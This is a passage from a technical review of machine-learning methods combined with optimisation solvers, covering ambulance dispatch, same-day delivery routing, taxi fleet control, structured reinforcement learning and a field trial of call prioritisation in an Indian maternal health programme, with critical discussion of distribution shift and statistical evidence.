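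With 50 ambulances, the linear model trained with added states had response times 8% longer than the home-base rule and 4% longer than the nearest-station rule. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer think the model was too simple to learn from so many poor states. This fits the theory of covariate shift under misspecification, since a model that can't be accurate everywhere becomes less accurate in common states as it fits unusual ones better. Their conclusion that the learned policies can beat both rules in every scenario is true of the best model in each scenario, but not of every model.

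DAgger took so much computing time that it was compared with the less compute-intensive method only at night. The table gives the reduction in average response time for the neural network.

| Fleet | Training | Against home base | Against nearest station | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Added states | 13.0% | 8.0% | 21 hours |
| 25 | DAgger | 13.9% | 8.9% | 171 hours |
| 50 | Added states | 11.5% | 14.8% | 30 hours |
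| 50 | DAgger | 14.2% | 17.5% | 230 hours |

DAgger outperformed ordinary imitation by 0.9 points with 25 ambulances and by about 2.7 points with 50, but took about eight times as much computing time. Its lead with 50 ambulances may be smaller than it appears in the table, because added states were generally not the best choice there.

The study also compared training on all days with training on one type of day. Weekends differ from weekdays in the number and location of calls, with 43% more calls on weekend nights than on weekday nights. Systems trained on all seven days always beat those trained only on weekends when tested on weekends, by up to 9.45 percentage points. A week contains only two weekend days, so the weekend-only systems probably overfitted, as Rautenstrauß and Schiffer also suggest. With so little data, variety mattered more than a close match to the test days. Weekday-only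 training was slightly better than pooled training in two of the four scenarios, by 1.5 to 3.9 points. The pooled data included weekends, so these results don't show how a system would do on a type of day it had never seen.

A planner with full information runs the fleet for the first hour of each test, so every policy starts from the same good positions, which makes the test easier. The trained system then has at most five hours to drift into worse positions, whereas a real service runs without resets. Travel times assume a constant speed of 30 km/h over straight-line distances. There is also no test of a system trained for 50 ambulances and used with 25, as would happen in a staff shortage.

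### Same-day deliveries

Plain imitation of an all-knowing planner can work well when mistakes have no lasting effect. *Combinatorial Optimization enriched Machine Learning to solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem* (Baty, Jungel and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that won the EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 competition. In the competition's problem, a delivery firm receives grocery orders throughout the day. Every hour it decides which orders to send out and plans the routes. It must send any order that would be late if it waited, but it can hold back others in the hope that they will share a van with later orders nearby.

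A neural network gives each open order a prize, and the solver chooses routes that maximise the prizes collected minus the driving costs. Baty and colleagues prove that in every state some set of prizes leads the solver to an optimal decision, for example very large prizes for the orders to dispatch and very negative ones for the rest. The network learns to set the prizes from the planner's routes, using a Fenchel-Young loss.

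The solver is a genetic search, which improves a pool of candidate routes and doesn't guarantee the optimum. Training worked, although the theory behind the loss assumes exact solutions.

The table shows how much more each policy cost than the all-knowing planner on 25 test problems, with 20 random versions of each.

| Policy | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Wait until the last moment | 74.1% |
| Send optional orders at random | 36.3% |
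| Send everything at once | 21.0% |
| Plan for one sampled future | 7.1% |
| Plan for nine sampled futures and take a majority vote | 7.0% |
| Trained network with solver | 5.2% |

The trained system had 90 seconds per decision, while the policy with nine sampled futures had 90 minutes. Baty and colleagues were surprised that imitation worked so well, because the usual view is that copying an all-knowing planner generalises poorly in problems with many stages.

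The rules of the competition may explain it. The firm has unlimited vans, so the state is just the list of open orders. If the system holds an order back for too long, the order becomes compulsory and leaves the list a few hours later, and no van is stranded in the wrong part of town. Mistakes therefore have shorter-lived effects than they would in an ambulance fleet. Baty and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited vans are unrealistic, and testing the method with a limited number would show whether it still works when the effects of mistakes last longer.

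Baty and colleagues also varied the demand, training separate systems on days with fewer orders than the test days, which had up to 100 new orders per hour. The extra cost was 8.7% after training at 10 orders per hour, 6.3% at 25, 5.2% at 50 and 7.4% at 75. It was highest, at 13.1%, after training on the busiest days, which were closest to the test demand. Baty and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between learning accurately from small problems and generalising to large ones.

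Differences of two or three percentage points in these experiments may be chance. When Baty and colleagues varied how long the planner searched for the routes to be copied, the extra cost ranged from 4.8% to 7.6% with no clear pattern. The 13.1% is too high to dismiss as chance, and it again shows that matching the size of the test problems does not guarantee good results.

Some of the network's features describe the distribution of future orders, such as typical travel times to other customers, and the test orders come from that same distribution. Without these features, the extra cost rose from 5.2% to 6.8%, still slightly below the extra cost of planning for nine futures. None of the tests covers a firm that opens in a new district, where it would have the wrong distribution.

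### Taxi fleets of different sizes

In *Learning-based Online Optimization for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Fleet Control*, Jungel, Parmentier and colleagues (2023) trained a similar system for a fleet of self-driving taxis. Every minute, the system accepts or rejects new ride requests, assigns the accepted ones to vehicles and moves idle vehicles towards predicted demand. A linear model scores the possible trips, and a path algorithm selects the best combination. The simulation used recorded taxi rides in Manhattan from 2015, between 9 and 10 a.m. on weekdays. They trained the system on five days of data and tested it on 20 others.

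The baselines were a greedy policy, which considers only current requests, and a sampling policy, which uses the same solver and adds randomly drawn future requests but doesn't train any scores. Of the two trained versions, the stronger also uses sampled requests, and the other learns the value of sending a vehicle to each area.

With 2,000 vehicles and 30% of the recorded requests, the stronger version earned 4.6% more profit than the greedy policy, while the sampling policy did no better than greedy. The stronger version's advantage grew to 14.8% when vehicles were scarce and shrank when they were plentiful. With more requests, its advantage over greedy averaged 13.1%, compared with 10.3% for the sampling policy. With fewer requests than in the base case, the trained versions still did better than greedy, but the sampling policy did worse because a single sampled future is then mostly noise.

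The stronger version did worse than the greedy policy in one case, when the goal was to serve as many customers as possible with only 500 vehicles, so the paper's statement that its learned policies always outperform greedy is not quite right. A neural network used in place of the linear model also did worse with small fleets because it overfitted.

These tests show that the training method works at many fleet sizes and levels of demand. They are weaker evidence that a single trained model works across that range, because Jungel and colleagues tuned the neural network separately for each scenario and recommend separate models for drastically different conditions. The researchers also say that a new city requires retraining.

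The horizon was one hour because computing the full-information plan for a longer period is too hard for large fleets. For longer operation, Jungel and colleagues suggest using a separate policy for each hour, and they report similar performance at other times of day. But the 10 o'clock policy would take over the vehicles wherever the 9 o'clock policy had left them, while its training examples start from the vehicle positions in the full-information plan. Simulating a whole day would show whether these handovers reduce performance.

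Results like these hold only under the assumptions of the simulation, as Li, Alharbi and colleagues (2025) stress in *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems*. They note, for example, that models based on queueing theory often assume a steady rate of requests, which may not reflect real demand over long periods. Jungel and colleagues avoid that assumption by using recorded requests. In their simulation, however, rejecting a customer has no effect on later demand. Real customers might stop using a service that often rejected them, and demand would then depend on the policy.

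### Learning without a planner to copy

A system that learns from its own decisions could avoid the mismatch between the planner's states and its own. Hoppe, Baty and colleagues (2025) do this in *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making*. They train the cost predictor with the help of a second neural network, the critic, which learns from experience to estimate a decision's long-run reward.

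1. Add random noise to the predicted scores several times and run the solver on each version, which gives a set of candidate decisions.
2. Use the critic to estimate the long-run reward of each candidate.
3. Average the candidates, with more weight on those that the critic rates highly. The average is the target.
4. Use a Fenchel-Young loss to move the predictor towards the target.

The target replaces the planner's decision, so training doesn't require a perfect plan. Because the states come from the system's own decisions, training also covers the situations its mistakes lead to. The method depends on the critic, whose estimates can be wrong for decisions the system has rarely tried.

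Hoppe and colleagues compared this method with imitation and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO treats the solver as part of its environment and adjusts the scores by trial and error. All three methods used the same type of network and the same solver, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training method, unlike the tests that compare networks with and without a solver.

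| Problem | Gain over imitation | Gain over PPO | Training time: new method, imitation, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle scheduling as orders arrive | about equal | 16% | 31, 12 and 3 minutes |
| Choosing which products to offer | 8% | 77% | 31, 3 and 5 minutes |
| Paths to a moving target on a grid | 78% | 92% | 34, 11 and 10 minutes |

The method also matched imitation on three single-decision problems. Training takes longer mostly because the solver runs up to 61 times per update, compared with 20 times for imitation and twice for PPO.

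Imitation did just as well in the scheduling problem, where orders arrive regardless of what the system does. It fell behind in the other two, where earlier decisions change the appeal of the products or the costs on the grid. A distribution shift caused by the system's own decisions would produce this pattern.

The quality of the planner is another possible explanation. In the grid problem, imitation copied a planner that the new method beat by 79%. Hoppe and colleagues call this planner the online optimum, but a policy that loses by so much can't have been optimal over the whole horizon. Imitation may have done badly there because it copied a poor planner. Adding a DAgger version would help separate the two explanations, since it would train on the states the system itself reaches but still copy the same planner.

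PPO's results also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 47 on the grid problem compared with 0.6 for the new method. All the test problems came from the same generators as the training problems, so the experiments don't show how well any of the three methods performs out of distribution.

### A field trial in an Indian health programme

Simulations can't show how people respond to a decision. Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023), in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, report what they believe to be the first real-world study of decision-focused learning. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends weekly recorded health messages to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the international poverty line. Many stop listening, and 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening,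 but there are far too few workers to call everyone.

The model treats a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A neural network uses data such as her age, income and education to predict four probabilities of her being engaged next week, one for each combination of whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. The solver turns these into a priority score called the Whittle index, which measures the value of a call in her current state. Health workers phone the women with the highest scores.

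Two-stage training fits the network to the recorded weeks by maximum likelihood. Regret cannot be the training target because nobody knows what an uncalled woman would have done after a call. The decision-focused version instead uses the old records to estimate how much engagement the new ranking would have produced, and trains the network to increase that estimate. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) introduced this method, using records of 7,668 women from an earlier study in the same programme.

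For the trial, Verma, Mate and colleagues trained both networks on five weeks of records from 19,944 women, collected between January and May 2022. They drew 9,000 women who had registered between April and June and divided them at random into three equal groups. One group received no calls. Health workers made 300 calls a week to each of the other two groups for six weeks, using the two-stage ranking for one and the decision-focused ranking for the other. The researchers followed all three groups for four more weeks.

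In the group without calls, the weekly losses of engagement since the start of the trial added up to 1,765.

| Group | Losses prevented | Share of the losses without calls | p-value against no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 181 | 10% | 0.48 |
| Decision-focused | 560 | 31% | 0.024 |

The decision-focused ranking clearly did better than no calls, while the two-stage ranking did not clearly do so. This doesn't establish that the decision-focused ranking was better than the two-stage one, and the main analysis of engagement doesn't test that directly. A rough calculation from the published effects (0.19 and 0.06 per woman) and their p-values gives a p-value of about 0.12 for the difference. The paper's significance analysis has an erratum, so the exact values need some caution.

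One direct comparison was statistically significant. Women in the decision-focused group listened to an average of 17 seconds more of each message in the two weeks after a call than before it, compared with 7 seconds more in the two-stage group. But the two rankings picked different women to call, so this comparison isn't randomised. A ranking that favours women who have just stopped listening will show a larger rise even if some of them would have resumed listening without a call.

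The prediction errors fit the theory well. Averaged over all the women, the decision-focused network was less accurate than the two-stage network, with an error of 0.31 in the predicted probabilities against 0.25. For the women who most needed a call, judged by their behaviour during the trial, its error was slightly lower, at 0.35 against 0.37. Of the women it ranked highest, 41% belonged in that group, compared with 22% for the two-stage network.

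A predictor that is most accurate for the women near the top of the list may do worse if the number of calls changes. Verma, Mate and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 people, training the network for budgets between 2 and 80 calls and then using it with a budget of 20. Training for the wrong budget reduced performance by at most 6%, a mild loss similar to those in the knapsack tests with moderate changes of capacity. In another simulation, decision-focused training had its largest advantage with only two records per person, and the advantage shrank as the number of records increased.

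### From the trial to the full programme

Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment* that the ranking system, called SAHELI, went into regular use in April 2022 and had reached more than 350,000 mothers when the project ended in 2025.

*Beyond Listenership* (2025) reports a later study of whether the calls changed behaviour as well as listening. The researchers randomly assigned 34,453 women to two groups. In the first, decision-focused learning chose whom to call, and about 35% of the women received calls. In the second, no one was called, but the researchers listed the women the system would have chosen so that they could compare them with the women called in the first group. Three months after each woman's expected delivery date, interviewers who didn't know her group asked about her health.

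Of the women who had received calls, 31% were still taking calcium pills, against 24% in the comparison group (p = 0.04). For iron pills the figures were 28% and 23%, which is weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.10). More of the women who had received calls could also give their baby's birth weight (p = 0.008). The survey was longer, and these were the questions that showed an improvement. Only about half of the women the interviewers tried to reach completed an interview. The study had no two-stage group, so it supports the calls, or the programme as a whole, but not the choice of training method.

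An earlier pilot with 23,003 women makes the comparison between methods even less certain. In the pilot, two-stage ranking reduced losses of engagement by 32% compared with no calls, about as much as decision-focused ranking did in the 2023 trial. In the trial, two-stage ranking reduced them by 10%. The two studies had different women, dates and numbers of calls, and chance also plays a part, so nobody can say which of these caused the fall. But the two-stage result differed between the studies by as much as the two methods differed within the trial.

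### Real data as a test of shift

The ambulance and taxi studies use real records of when and where people called, and simulate the results of dispatch decisions. Emergencies don't depend on where the ambulances wait, so researchers can replay the same day under any policy. They could easily test on a later season, or on a day with a storm or a large public event, but the published tests only use data from within a few weeks of the training data or from the same hour of the day.

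The health programme has real consequences, but the researchers had little control over the distribution shift. The women in the trial registered later than most of those in the training records. The trial groups also had 10% of their women called each week, whereas only 3% of the weekly changes in the training records followed a call. The network therefore had to learn to predict the effect of calls from roughly 2,400 to 3,000 examples, and Verma, Mate and colleagues point out that this shortage hurt the two-stage network's accuracy. A different call rate or a later group of women might have changed the ranking of the methods, and one trial isn't enough to tell in which direction.

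Full deployment leaves no comparison group, because every woman's calls follow the same ranking. The organisation could keep a small random share of the women on a two-stage ranking and repeat the comparison every year as the population changes. If the true difference between the methods is as large as the 2023 trial suggests, about 10,000 women in each group, out of the 350,000 the programme reached, would give an 80% chance of detecting it.
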